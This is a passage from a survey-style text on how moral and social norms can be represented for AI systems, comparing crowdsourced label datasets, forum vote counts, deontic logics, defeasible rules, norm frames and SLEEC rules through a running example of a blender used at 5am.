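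The two examples also have different problems. Under Bicchieri's definition, avoiding soy because of an allergy is not a social norm, and neither is brushing your teeth. The coffee rule may well be a social norm among Mormons, but the label omits the group.

A fixed list of labels also forces a choice among them, even when the question is about degree. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires. One asks people to rate statements such as "An action/behaviour is right if it is socially accepted" from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Delphi could answer only −1, 0 or 1, so Fraser and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each statement and added up the answers, counting a neutral one as half a point. On another questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement, so they tested how many mild denials it would reject, such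 as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". This gives a graded score, but it isn't clear that the number of rejections measures strength of conviction. It may partly measure how the model handles words like "rarely" and "sometimes".

Delphi gives every input a verdict. Even its middle label, "discretionary", is a verdict that the choice is up to the individual. Someone asked about using a blender at 5am might want to know whether anyone is within earshot, but Delphi, unlike Scruples, has no label for needing more information. It also has no label for questions that aren't about morality.

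Fraser and colleagues also found that Delphi's answers resembled the known views of young, English-speaking North Americans. In those answers, personal autonomy ranked above community and divinity, and care and fairness were the most important moral concerns. Talat and colleagues have a deeper objection to learning ethics from such data. They argue that people work out what is right through debate and dissent, so an average of opinions at one moment can't replace that process.

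Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, replied that they were only describing opinion, but they also drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting people's judgments about many cases and looking for the principles behind them. They give two reasons for working upwards from cases. AI systems of the time couldn't apply abstract principles to complicated situations, and society hasn't agreed on the principles, so scientists who chose them would be imposing their own values. The first reason is much weaker now that language models can follow long written instructions. The second still holds, though choosing whose judgments to collect is also a choice about values.

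Jiang and colleagues concede that crowdworkers share prejudices and that examples alone won't correct them. After the public criticism, they changed the online demo to make clear it was for research and updated the software to prevent racist and sexist answers. They also gathered about 200,000 more annotations on queries from the demo, many about gender and race, and trained a new version, Delphi+. To test for bias, they combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, as in "women have the right to equal pay". Delphi's output did not affirm 1.3% of the resulting statements, and for Delphi+ the figure was 0.68%. When annotators gave different answers to the same query, Jiang and colleagues kept all the answers in the training data.

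### Counting votes

Labels remain popular despite these problems because they are easy to collect and score. Lourie and colleagues collected over 600,000 judgments from people who were already voting for their own reasons. A program can score a predicted label by comparing two values, whereas a free-text rule can be right in many different wordings. Researchers can also count labels and report that 12 neighbours out of 20 chose "wrong", but there is no obvious way to average "It's rude" and "It's fine if the walls are thick". Keeping the counts partly answers the complaint about averaging, because they include the minority's judgments.

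Galarnyk and colleagues recorded disagreement through workers' estimates of agreement. These form a distribution of beliefs about other people's opinions, which is close to what Bicchieri's definition requires. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the opinions themselves, using 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from r/amitheasshole. Every dilemma has at least 50 verdicts, so the share of each verdict is much more precise than for a typical Scruples anecdote.

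For each dilemma, Chen and colleagues record the share of verdicts in the minority, from 0 (consensus) to 0.5 (an even split). They also have a language model classify each comment as certain or uncertain, which gives the share of certain comments on each side. These shares distinguish cases that vote counts alone would merge, such as a 60–40 split over the blender where both sides are certain and one where most of the 60% are uncertain.

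However, they reduced the forum's verdicts to two labels, based on whether the person telling the story was at fault. They merged "everyone is at fault" into "the author is at fault", and "no one is at fault" into "the author is not at fault". The resulting record doesn't show whether voters also blamed the other person. Vote counts also don't show why people disagree. For example, some of the 40% who accept the blender may just be imagining a house with thick walls.

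Chen and colleagues also tested how seeing these distributions affects people's judgments. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, then either saw information about other people's verdicts or did an unrelated task, and then judged the dilemmas again. Participants who saw how the verdicts were split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Their confidence also rose more often, in 25.9% of the judgments where it still could, compared with 8.6% in the control group. These results are a reason for caution about using forum votes to measure independent opinion. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, partly to make the votes more independent, but a voter can read the other replies before writing one.

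## Obligations and permissions written in deontic logic

In deontic logic, someone writes norms and facts as formulas, and fixed rules of inference determine what else is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The logic is meant for questions that a vote on a single case leaves open. For example, a vote on running a blender at 5am doesn't settle whether a tenant may run one at 6am, or whether she owes her neighbours an apology if she has woken them. The simplest version of the logic leads to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts, and logicians added most later devices to avoid them.

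### Standard deontic logic

Von Wright launched the modern field in 1951 by adapting modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The benchmark system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) is standard deontic logic, also known as KD. It starts from ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q stand for statements that are true or false, and ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine them. The arrow has a thin meaning here: p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. KD adds one operator, O, so that Op reads "it is obligatory that p". Permission and prohibition are abbreviations:

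- Pp (p is permitted) means ¬O¬p.
- Fp (p is forbidden) means O¬p.

If b stands for "you run the blender at 5am", the norm is Fb, or equivalently O¬b. The system has two axioms about O, which give it its name, and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional ought to hold and its first part ought to hold, then its second part ought to hold.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
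- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

Logicians usually interpret these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A model assigns each world a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory in the first world is true. Op is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. The actual world doesn't have to be acceptable, so the logic can represent violations, such as a blender running while O¬b is true.

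Obligation implies permission because each world in the model must have at least one world that is acceptable relative to it, a condition called seriality. If Op is true, p holds in every acceptable world. Since there is at least one such world, p holds in some acceptable world, which is the condition for Pp. Without seriality, there might be no acceptable worlds. Every statement would then hold trivially in all of them, so everything would be obligatory and nothing would be permitted.

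*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) points out that first-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some", can't derive "you may" from "you must" without an added axiom, even for something as simple as handing in an assignment. The deontic logic KD has this axiom built in.

Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations. Suppose a tenant promises her flatmate a smoothie at 5am and promises her neighbour to keep the blender off. If b means that she runs the blender, her promises can be written as Ob and O¬b, which contradict each other under D. Dropping D makes the formulas consistent, but they then imply that everything is obligatory, including flooding the building. The formula b → (¬b → q) is a theorem for any q, so necessitation makes it obligatory, and two uses of K then give Oq. Logics that allow conflicts have to weaken some other principle, and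 they can lose harmless inferences about unrelated obligations.

KD also has no symbol for the person a norm addresses. O¬b was about "you" only because b stood for a sentence about you. Logicians therefore add an operator for agency, written E here, so that Ep means "Jane brings it about that p". If p is "the blender is running", O¬Ep forbids Jane to run the blender, while OE¬p requires her to make sure it stays off, perhaps by locking it away from her flatmate.

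### Ross's paradox

In 1941, before von Wright's system existed, Alf Ross described a problem that also affects KD. In KD, if you ought to mail a letter, it follows that you ought to mail it or burn it. The formula m → (m ∨ f) is a theorem, where m is "you mail the letter" and f is "you burn it". Necessitation gives O(m → (m ∨ f)), and K turns this into Om → O(m ∨ f). In general, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, a principle called inheritance.

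The blender norm has the same consequence. O¬b implies that you ought to keep the blender off or vacuum the hall, so a tenant who vacuums at 5am has fulfilled an obligation. Defenders of the logic reply that this is only odd to say, because nobody who knew that the letter ought to be mailed would tell you merely to mail it or burn it. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, also note that people usually attribute the paradox to the way "or" works in ordinary language. The reply is convincing as long as a program checks an act against all of its obligations, because O¬b and any ban on vacuuming still hold. It's less convincing if a program picks one derived obligation and looks for the easiest way to meet it.

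Inheritance causes a worse problem with "and". Suppose we write "you ought to help a neighbour who has been robbed" as O(h ∧ r), where h is "you help him" and r is "he has been robbed". Inheritance then implies O(r), which means that he ought to have been robbed. Arthur Prior published this problem, the Good Samaritan paradox, in 1958. Some logicians have responded by rejecting inheritance, but unless something replaces it, "you ought to keep the blender and the vacuum cleaner off" no longer implies that you ought to keep the blender off. Others say the mistake is in the formula, since the duty to help holds only *if* someone has been robbed, but KD handles such conditions badly.

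### Chisholm's paradox in the blender case

Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a man who ought to go to help his neighbours. A version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a broken promise and an apology, and it fits the blender almost without change. Let a stand for "you apologize to your neighbours". The following statements can all be true together:

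1. You ought not to run the blender: O¬b.
2. It ought to be that if you don't run it, you don't apologize: O(¬b → ¬a).
3. If you run it, you ought to apologize: b → Oa.
4. You run it: b.

An obligation like the one to apologize is called contrary-to-duty, because it applies only when someone has violated another obligation. KD derives a contradiction from these statements in four steps:

5. O¬b → O¬a, from 2 by axiom K.
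6. O¬a, from 1 and 5.
7. Oa, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬a, from 7 by axiom D.

Steps 6 and 8 contradict each other, even though it is ordinary and consistent for a building to have these norms and for a tenant to break one.

The two conditional statements have different forms, with O outside the brackets in one and inside the conditional in the other, so one remedy is to write them alike. One way is to write "if you run it, you ought to apologize" as O(b → a). But this already follows from O¬b. The blender is off in every acceptable world, so b → a is true in all of them, and so is "if you run the blender, you set fire to the kitchen". The other way is to write the statement about not apologizing as ¬b → O¬a. But this follows from b alone, because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Both changes avoid the contradiction, but each makes one statement redundant, although in English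 none of the four follows from the others.

Giving up axiom D doesn't solve the problem either, because you would still be obliged both to apologize and not to apologize. It would also follow that O(¬b ∧ a), meaning you ought to leave the blender off and apologize for running it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

Adding times to the formulas handles the apology, which comes later than the 5am ban, but not "if you run the blender, you ought to run it on the lowest setting", which applies at the same moment as the ban. Once you run it, you ought to run it on the lowest setting. You can't do that without running it, so by inheritance you ought to run it, which contradicts the ban. Forrester's original version of this puzzle, from 1984, is about a man who ought to kill gently if he kills at all.

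### Conditional obligation

Another approach is to write conditional obligations with a single two-place operator instead of combining O with the arrow. O(q | p) means "if p, it is obligatory that q", and its notation comes from conditional probability. Von Wright was already using an operator of this kind in 1956, before Chisholm's paper. Bengt Hansson gave it a meaning in 1969 by ranking worlds from best to worst. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation Oq is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

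The ranking repairs a basic limitation of KD, which only separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones. It can't represent the fact that waking the neighbours and apologizing is better than waking them and not apologizing. A ranking for the blender, of the same shape as one in Pigozzi and van der Torre, can:

| Rank | Blender at 5am | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
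| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

The blender is off in the best world overall, so O¬b is true. Among the worlds where the blender is off, the best has no apology, so O(¬a | ¬b) is true. Among the worlds where it runs, the best has an apology, so O(a | b) is true. Adding the fact that the blender ran does not lead to a contradiction.

The drawback becomes clear when the tenant asks at 8am what she should do. This logic doesn't let her conclude from b and O(a | b) that she ought to apologize (Oa). Instead, O¬a is true, because in the best world she has nothing to apologize for. The logic therefore gives her the wrong answer, even though it correctly represents that someone who runs a blender ought to apologize.

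This is a choice between two rules of inference. Factual detachment derives Oa from b and O(a | b). Deontic detachment derives O¬a from O¬b and O(¬a | ¬b). Accepting both without restriction brings the contradiction back, and Hansson's semantics keeps only deontic detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of what use such conditionals are if nobody can draw a conclusion from them when their condition is met. Another drawback is that O(q | p) is primitive, so its meaning no longer comes from the separate meanings of "if" and "ought".

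Other logicians keep factual detachment and give up deontic detachment. In their logic, it follows at 8am that the tenant ought to apologize, but that conclusion can also follow too early. If she is still in bed at 4:55 but will in fact run the blender, it already follows that she ought to apologize, although she could still leave the blender off and have nothing to apologize for.

A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more:

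□p ∧ O(q | p) → Oq

Here □p means "it is settled that p". At 4:55 nothing is settled, and the tenant's only duty is to leave the blender off. By 8am it is settled that she ran it, and she ought to apologize. This advice seems right at both times, and a program with a clock could often apply it. But if the model contains only worlds where the blender ran, "you ought not to run it" is no longer true in that model. The program must separately record that the ban was in force at 5am and that she broke it.

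José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. The tenant's ideal obligation is to leave the blender off and not apologize, but given that she has decided to run it, her actual obligation is to apologize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that this makes duties too easy to escape. If the actual obligation is the one that should guide her, she can replace her duty to leave the blender off with a duty to apologize merely by deciding to run it. The objection is strong because she can still change her mind.

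### Rules that hold by default

Exceptions need different treatment from violations. The patient who needs liquid food doesn't violate the ban, because that need overrides it. Suppose someone writes the ban as "if it is night and someone nearby is asleep, then Fb" and adds "if a patient needs liquid food, then Pb". When both conditions are met, KD yields both O¬b and ¬O¬b, a contradiction. Adding "and no patient needs liquid food" to the ban's conditions would fix this case, but each further exception would need its own clause, and the user would have to rule out every exception before applying the ban.

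KD also cannot store the ban as an item that people can rank or repeal. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that the logic represents the obligations and permissions that result from norms in a given situation, but not the norms themselves. Input/output logic was a response to this problem. It stores each norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what it requires, and a separate procedure works out which obligations result from the facts. Defeasible deontic logic also keeps norms as separate rules and adds a way to settle conflicts between them.

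Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define a defeasible theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a priority relation. The rules come in three types, so there are five components in all:

- Facts are statements that the theory treats as certain.
- Strict rules, written →, make their conclusion certain whenever their conditions are certain.
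- Defeasible rules, written ⇒, support a conclusion that contrary evidence can defeat.
- Defeaters, written ⇝, can block a conclusion but can't establish one.
- The priority relation, written >, specifies which of two conflicting rules is stronger. It can't contain cycles.

The deontic version, which Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use for an Australian telecommunications code, marks obligations with [O], prohibitions with [F] and permissions with [P]. In this notation, a small theory of the blender might look like this:

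| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | fiveAM, blockOfFlats, sleeperNearby, needsLiquidFood |
| r1 (strict) | fiveAM, blockOfFlats → night |
| r2 (defeasible) | night, sleeperNearby ⇒ [F] runBlender |
| r3 (defeasible) | needsLiquidFood ⇒ [P] runBlender |
| r4 (defeater) | sleeperWearsEarplugs ⇝ [P] runBlender |
| Priority | r3 > r2 |

A defeasible proof resembles an argument with an opponent. To prove a conclusion, you need a rule that supports it and whose conditions you can prove, and the opposite conclusion must not be certain. You then have to answer every rule for the opposite conclusion. You can do this by showing that its conditions fail, or by producing a stronger rule on your own side whose conditions are met. For the permission to run the blender, the proof goes as follows:

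1. The patient's need is a fact, so r3 supports [P] runBlender.
2. No fact or strict rule makes [F] runBlender certain.
3. The only rule for the prohibition is r2. Its conditions are met, because r1 establishes that it is night and the sleeper is a fact, so the proof can't dismiss it.
4. But r3 is stronger than r2, so the prohibition loses and the permission is proved.

The prohibition cannot be proved because r3 opposes it and no stronger rule supports it. If the patient recovers and someone deletes the fact needsLiquidFood, r3 no longer applies and the prohibition can be proved again without changing any rule. If the need remains but someone deletes the priority, the two rules block each other and neither conclusion can be proved.

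If nobody needs liquid food but the sleeper wears earplugs, the defeater r4 blocks the prohibition without establishing a permission. That may be the right result if the earplugs make it doubtful that the blender would wake anyone but don't show that running it is fine.

The rule r2 doesn't mention patients. Horner and colleagues also leave exceptions out of the prohibition when they encode the telecommunications code, under which a supplier must not close a customer's complaint but may do so if, for example, the customer consents. They had language models write the rules, and they marked a prohibition as faulty when it listed the absence of every exception among its conditions. The only condition it needed was "this is a complaint". Writing rules by hand is slow, and they cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder gets through only four or five pages of legal text a day.

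Rules of this form can also handle Chisholm's case, since a rule's conditions may include obligations and prohibitions as well as facts. One could add:

r5: runBlender, [F] runBlender ⇒ [O] apologize

A tenant who runs the blender for a smoothie meets both conditions and ought to apologize. If the tenant runs it for the patient, the theory no longer yields the prohibition, so it doesn't yield a duty to apologize either. Many people would apologize to the neighbours anyway, and representing that duty would require another rule.

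A defeasible deontic logic needs to distinguish violations from exceptions, and some don't. Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate the difference with regulations for a holiday cottage, based on an example by Prakken and Sergot. There ought to be no fence, but if there is one it ought to be white, and if the cottage is near a cliff there ought to be a fence. A white fence far from any cliff violates the ban on fences, while a fence near a cliff falls under an exception. If a logic withdraws the ban whenever a fence exists, it can no longer represent the violation, which is known as the drowning problem. Daniel Bonevac's defeasible treatment of Chisholm's paradox faces a similar objection. It avoids the contradiction by never deriving the obligation not to apologize. This treats the obligation as overridden, when it seems more accurate to say that the person has violated it.

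### Norm frames

In the blender theory, someone had to decide that the patient's need outranks the neighbours' sleep and write r3 > r2. Olson and Forbus developed a format that derives such priorities from the order and breadth of people's statements. It is meant for machines that learn norms from conversation, one sentence at a time. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour, possibly given some context. In its opening example, a voice assistant has no norm against announcing the weather while Olson is asleep.

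A norm frame has a slot for each part of this definition. For the blender, with the logical notation put into words and variables marked by question marks, it could be:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | it is night, and ?person is asleep near ?agent |
| Behaviour | ?act is an act of running a blender, and ?agent performs ?act |
| Evaluation | impermissible |

The evaluation is always obligatory, optional or impermissible, the same three-way division as in KD. The behaviour slot represents an act as a thing with properties, so a narrower norm lists more properties, such as the speed setting or the person the smoothie is for.

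*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, the paper with Karli and her medical records, adds rules for conflicts between frames. Suppose a landlady tells a kitchen robot not to run appliances at night, and later says that it may run the blender at night. Because a blender is an appliance, the later permission creates an exception to the ban. If she gives the permission first, the later, broader ban cancels it completely. A narrow ban also overrides a broad permission, whichever came first. The rules therefore favour prohibition, which makes sense for medical records because a wrongly shared fact can't be taken back.

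The rules in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* are less convincing for household norms, because they compare how broad two norms are by behaviour alone, not by context. Suppose the landlady says, "Don't run the blender when the baby is asleep", and a week later, "You may run the blender." Both sentences concern the same behaviour, so the later permission overrides the prohibition, even while the baby is asleep. Most people would assume she still wanted the blender off during the baby's sleep.

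The format also needs a default for acts that nobody has mentioned. The paper offers two options. Either everything is forbidden until someone permits it, which suits private information, or everything is permitted until someone forbids it, which suits walking or sitting. KD has no such default because every act is already obligatory, optional or forbidden.

When the robot plans, it uses the frames only to check whether a plan it has already chosen for some other reason is permissible. The paper therefore treats "obligatory" and "optional" alike, as permissions. The rule "You must apologize" would allow the robot to apologize but would never prompt it to.

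Each frame belongs to one speaker and has a time stamp. To infer a group's norms from these frames, Olson adds a separate mathematical theory of evidence for estimating what a population believes from what its members say.

### SLEEC rules

Townsend and colleagues (2022) proposed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules to help philosophers, lawyers and other experts who don't write logic specify how a robot should behave. Each rule starts with a default and adds exceptions in order. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a nursing home. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, it should instead leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

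A kitchen robot could have a rule of the same shape:

- **When** the user asks for a smoothie, **then** the robot should run the blender,
- **unless** it is night and someone nearby is asleep, **in which case** it should not run the blender and should tell the user why,
- **unless** the user needs liquid food now, **in which case** it should run the blender.

Translating this into logic depends on the meaning of "unless". It is tempting to read "p unless q" as "p if and only if not q", but Troquard and colleagues show that this is too strong. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't imply that she misses it if she is in Rome, because one can add without contradiction that she may still join remotely. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they translate "p unless q" as ¬q → p, which leaves open what happens when q is true. The phrase "in which case" then fills the gap:

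p unless q, in which case r = (¬q → p) ∧ (q → r)

Applying this definition to each exception in turn breaks a rule into separate conditionals. For the kitchen robot, let u be "the user asks for a smoothie", s "it is night and someone nearby is asleep" and m "the user needs liquid food now". Let three further letters stand for obligations: r to run the blender, n not to run it, and t to tell the user why. The rule becomes:

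(u ∧ ¬s → r) ∧ (u ∧ s ∧ ¬m → n ∧ t) ∧ (u ∧ s ∧ m → r)

If a user who needs liquid food asks at 5am while a neighbour is asleep, only the last conditional has all its conditions met, and r follows. There is no contradiction to resolve and no priority relation, because the order of the exceptions determines which conditional applies.

This translation uses no deontic operators. It represents an obligation as another letter, so ordinary, widely available software can process the rules. Troquard and colleagues regard this as the main advantage, and they recommend specialized deontic logics only for norms that don't fit the pattern. However, the translation doesn't rule out conflicting obligations as KD does. Nothing in the formula connects r with n, so if another rule required the robot to run the blender when this one forbade it, both letters could be true without contradiction. Someone who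 wants the software to detect the conflict has to add ¬(r ∧ n), which has the same effect as axiom D for this one act.

Missing information can also change the result in ways the English rule doesn't show. Suppose the robot knows that a neighbour is asleep but not whether the user has a medical need. In classical logic, neither of the last two conditionals applies, and the robot can conclude only that one of the two outcomes is required. Troquard and colleagues also write their curtain rule in two logic programming languages, where a statement counts as false if the program can't prove it. If the kitchen rule were written that way, the robot would assume that there is no medical need and refuse to make the smoothie.

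## Expressiveness: what each format can say

A format can be expressive in two senses. It can represent a distinction, which means that norms that differ in that respect get different records. The record can also determine what follows from the distinction, so that anyone who applies the format's rules to the same record and facts gets the same result. The free-text record "It is rude, but not unsafe, to run a blender at 5am" represents the difference between rudeness and danger, but it doesn't determine what that difference implies, such as whether a tenant who is late for work may run the blender anyway. The deontic formula F(RunBlender), which forbids running a blender, contains nothing about rudeness or danger. But if Ana is running a blender, the formula does determine that she is violating a norm.

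### Rude and unsafe

"Rude" is a thick term, a word that both evaluates and describes. *What are Thick Concepts?* (Eklund, 2011) lists it with words like "brutality" and "gratitude", and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "right".

Running a blender at 5am is rude, and running one without its lid in a shared kitchen is unsafe. A fixed label could mark both acts as *wrong*, and a deontic rule could forbid both, but different things would excuse them. If all the neighbours say they don't mind the noise, the first act stops being rude, but their consent can't make the second act safe. A record that doesn't distinguish the two loses information that matters for new cases.

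One way to put "rude" into a formal rule is to split it into a description and an evaluation. The description becomes a predicate, a symbol that is true or false of a given case, and the evaluation becomes an operator such as F (forbidden). Philosophers disagree about whether this split is possible. In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that if an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, it follows that the act is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, that by the same reasoning anyone who accepts that something is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd, and therefore bad in some way, but many people see nothing bad in it. Foot answers that a person who refuses to call dried plums "prunes" is still eating prunes. This defends the step from the description to the word, but not the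 step from the word to the condemnation, which a prohibition also needs.

John McDowell's argument from 1981 is more general. Applied to "rude", it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If "rude" splits into an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same acts, an outsider could learn which acts are rude without understanding what people find bad about rudeness.
2. An outsider couldn't do this, because she wouldn't know how to apply the word to new cases.
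3. Therefore "rude" doesn't split in this way.

An outsider could memorize that it is rude to run a blender at 5am and to point at strangers, and still not know whether it is rude to start a washing machine at midnight.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses the argument to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick, with no separate parts, but the argument doesn't establish that view. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that outsiders can't master thick terms, and still divide the terms into parts. In their analysis, a courageous act is good because someone accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of greater goods. The parts are distinct, but one of them, "greater goods", is itself evaluative. A similar analysis of "rude" might be that the act is bad because of certain unspecified features of how it treats other people.

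Both views imply that no list of neutral conditions gives the meaning of "rude". A logic can include a predicate Rude(x), but a person or a trained model still has to judge when it is true. A language model may be able to do this because, unlike McDowell's outsider, it learned the word from the writing of people who use it to criticize one another.

Words like "rude" would be easier to formalize if the evaluation weren't part of their meaning and people merely conveyed it by using them. Rude(x) would then be an ordinary description, to which someone could attach a prohibition. In support of this view, people who reject the ideal of chastity tend to avoid even asking "Is Isolde chaste?", which suggests that using the word conveys the evaluation even when the sentence doesn't claim that she is chaste. But it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel and not bad in any way, and most philosophers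 place the evaluation in the meaning. On either view, a rule against rude acts should be defeasible, because rudeness is sometimes called for, as when someone cuts off a neighbour's racist joke.

### Degrees of wrongness and acts beyond duty

English has many ways to say how wrong something is, from "a bit inconsiderate" to "monstrous". A fixed list of labels can express only as many degrees as it has labels, and KD, the standard deontic logic, can express none, because an act is either forbidden or not. A numerical scale from bad to good would allow more degrees, though the annotations in Social Chemistry 101 suggest that a single scale loses information.

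Forbes and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the action in each rule of thumb on three scales: how bad or good it is (−2 to 2), how many people would probably agree with that judgment (0 to 4), and cultural pressure, meaning how strongly people feel pushed towards the action or away from it. Forbes and colleagues then multiplied judgment by agreement to get a score from −8 (everyone agrees that it's very bad) to 8 (everyone agrees that it's very good), and plotted the score against pressure.

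In most of the rules, people feel pressure to do good things and avoid bad ones, but there are many exceptions. Some actions are clearly good or bad, yet people feel no pressure either way. Others are scored as neutral, but people still feel pressure about them, as they might about wearing a dressing gown to a residents' meeting.

Multiplying judgment by agreement to get a single score loses information. If the ratings are whole numbers, there are 25 combinations of judgment and agreement but only 13 different products. An action that everyone agrees is bad scores −4 (−1 × 4), and so does one judged very bad with middling agreement (−2 × 2). A score of 0 can mean that the action is neutral or that hardly anyone shares the judgment that it is bad, so some actions that appear neutral in the plot may not be.

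A second plot avoids this problem by keeping judgment and agreement separate. Pressure follows moral judgment when agreement is high but diverges from it when agreement is low, and even some neutral actions then come with strong pressure.

Forbes and colleagues warn that the plots are only illustrations, because the ratings are ordered categories rather than quantities. Most rules also had ratings from only one worker, so the plots are better evidence that people distinguish wrongness from pressure than of how much pressure exists. But if people answer the two questions differently, one number can't store both answers. A program needs the pressure rating to predict what tenants will do, or the moral judgment to give moral advice.

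Acts beyond duty cause a different problem. Suppose a tenant has to use her blender at 5am, so she leaves earplugs outside every door on her floor the evening before. This is praiseworthy, but nobody could demand it. KD can only classify it as optional, the same as a morally neutral act such as making toast. Delphi's label "good" distinguishes it from making toast but not from duties such as keeping a promise.

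Free text can express that an act is good but not required in one sentence, such as "It's kind to leave earplugs, but you don't have to." Ranking possible worlds from best to worst doesn't capture this, because whatever holds in all the best worlds counts as obligatory. If worlds with earplugs are better than worlds without them, the tenant has a duty to leave them. Logicians have developed special systems for acts beyond duty, which they call supererogation. Paul McNamara's chapter on these in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021) is about 150 pages long.

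### Exceptions, violations and groups

A label scheme can include an exception only as one more labelled description, such as "running a blender at 5am for a patient who can't chew", *acceptable*, with nothing connecting it to the label it is an exception to. KD handles exceptions worse, because if night → O¬b is true, it stays true whatever condition is added to "night", so (night ∧ patient) → O¬b is true too. Xavier Parent explains in the handbook that conditional obligations based on a ranking of worlds don't have this consequence. The blender is off in the best of the worlds where it is night, but it may be on in the best of the worlds where it is night and a patient needs liquid food.

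An exception can be encoded incorrectly even in a format designed for exceptions. In an example from Olson, Karli tells a machine not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula. Later she adds that she's okay with it if her baby son, who is sensitive to smells, is asleep. Olson stores this addition as the context of the original norm frame and interprets the result as permission to cook while the baby sleeps. But the frame's evaluation is still "impermissible", so by Olson's own definitions it forbids cooking this way while the baby sleeps and doesn't apply when the baby is awake, which is the reverse of what Karli meant. Recording the exception correctly requires a second frame with the evaluation "optional".

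English can easily express a duty that arises only after a violation, such as "If you wake your neighbours, apologize." KD can't satisfactorily combine this duty with the ban on waking them, as Chisholm's paradox showed, but conditional and defeasible logics can. "Apologizing for running the blender at 5am" can be labelled *good*, but the label doesn't show that the apology is owed because a norm was broken.

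To represent a norm that only some groups hold, a label scheme needs a second input, which changes the function from f: D → L to f: D × G → L, where G is a list of groups. A logic that only has letters for whole statements can't represent well the differences between Olson's examples, wearing dress shoes at a wedding in America and wearing shoes in the home in Korea. It also needs symbols for people, objects and places, which Olson's norm frames have. Each frame belongs to one speaker, so the frames also keep the people who hold a norm separate from the place where it applies.

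### "Ought" in English and O in logic

Linguists and philosophers have found many differences between O and the English "ought". Fabrizio Cariani surveys them in another chapter of the handbook. One is that "ought" is weaker than "must". A flatmate can say, "You ought to leave a note for the neighbours, but you don't have to." Olson's program translates "should", "ought to" and "must" all as "obligatory". If "ought to" and "have to" both become O in this way, the flatmate's advice becomes the contradiction Op ∧ ¬Op.

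The meaning of words like "must" and "ought" depends on context. "Must" expresses a norm in "You must turn the blender off" and a conclusion from evidence in "That must be a blender." In Angelika Kratzer's influential theory, it has the same core meaning in both. The context supplies a set of relevant possible worlds and a ranking of them, and a sentence with "must" is true if the rest of the sentence holds in all the best of those worlds. An "if" clause narrows the set to worlds where the clause is true. "If you ran the blender, you ought to apologize" therefore means that you apologize in all the best of the relevant worlds where you ran it.

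This is close to the two-place operator O(q | p), but "if" and "ought" each have their own meaning. The same account of "if" also works with "may" and "must", so neither needs its own two-place operator.

Other differences affect what follows from a statement. In an example by Frank Jackson, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate, the leading expert on a subject, to review a book. If he accepts, he will never write the review. Jackson judges that the professor ought to accept and write it, but that it's false that he ought to accept. In KD, O(a ∧ w) implies Oa, so these judgments can't both be true. Cariani adds that Jackson's judgment holds even if the professor is only very unlikely to write the review. Kai von Fintel objects that it sounds contradictory to say, "Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept." Cariani, who rejects the KD inference, concedes that its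 critics have said little to explain why this sounds contradictory.

What people ought to do can also depend on what they know. Suppose a group of miners is trapped in either shaft A or shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and they can block only one shaft against flood water. Blocking the wrong shaft would drown all the miners, while blocking neither would save most of them. It seems right that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, that they ought to block B if the miners are in B, and that as things stand they ought to block neither. These statements conflict when written with KD's arrow, because the miners are in one of the shafts, so the rescuers already have a duty to block that shaft.

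Several of the proposed solutions, including Kratzer's, are formal theories. The differences between O and ordinary "ought" therefore show only that O doesn't represent the ordinary word, and another logic still might. A norm translated into KD can lose part of its meaning even if the translator finds the right predicates.

### The spirit of a norm

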